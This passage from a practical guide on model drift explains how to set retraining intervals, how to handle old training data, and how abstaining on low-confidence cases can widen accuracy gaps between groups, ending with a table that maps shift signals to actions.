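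If accuracy falls steadily, a simple calculation gives a starting point. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining and testing a model, and let $a$ be the amount that each month of age adds to the monthly cost of errors. Retraining every $T$ months costs $c/T$ a month, and the errors due to age cost $aT/2$ a month on average. The total is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

If retraining costs £6,000 and each month since the last retraining adds £750 to the monthly cost of errors, the best interval is four months. This calculation doesn't cover sudden changes such as a new refund policy, which requires new training data at once. Gradual drift in vocabulary can wait for the next scheduled retraining.

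How much old training data to keep depends on the kind of shift. If only the inputs have changed, old examples still have the right answers, and they may contain rare groups that the recent data lack. If the right answers have changed, the team has to relabel or remove the affected examples. The training data should also include a random sample of the cases that the old model hid or rejected, because its logs leave them out. Before release, the team should compare the old and new models on the same recent sample, group by group.

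### Letting the model decline to answer

While a team collects new data, it can have the model pass its least confident cases to a person. This usually raises average accuracy on the remaining cases, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that it can also widen the gaps between groups. The outcome depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Suppose errors in a large group mostly have low confidence, while a spurious correlation makes the model confident in its errors on a small group:

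| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Cases passed to a person | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Errors among those cases | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Accuracy on the remaining cases | 97.5% | 57.1% | 93.9% |

Average accuracy rises by 7 points, but accuracy in the small group falls by 3 and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 40. A larger share of the small group's cases also has to wait for a person. A team that tracked only the average would consider the change a success.

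Letting a model decline to answer can still work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups when it answers everything. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes using group DRO to train such models. A team should therefore reduce the accuracy gap between groups before it lets the model abstain, then track the share of cases the model declines and its accuracy on the rest for each group.

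### From signal to action

| Signal | Likely cause | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of predictions changes | Label shift, if each class looks the same as before | Label some cases from each predicted class | Estimate the new frequencies and adjust the probabilities |
| A known group's share of traffic grows | Subpopulation shift | Measure accuracy on that group | Leave the model alone if the group does well; otherwise rebalance or collect data |
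| Requests arrive from a new region, device or site | Domain shift | Label about 100 of them | Pass uncertain cases to people while collecting data for retraining |
| Errors rise while inputs and predictions stay the same | Concept shift | Relabel some old examples under the current rules | Correct the outdated labels and retrain |
| One input changes suddenly for everyone | Software fault | Compare raw records from before and after the last update | Fix the code before touching the model |
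| A drift test raises an alarm, but labelled accuracy is steady in every group | Harmless shift | Repeat with the next labelled sample | Keep the model and update the test's reference data |
| Average accuracy is steady, but one group's accuracy falls | A failure that the average hides | Label more of that group and read the errors | Retrain the last layer on balanced data, or collect more data if the features are inadequate |
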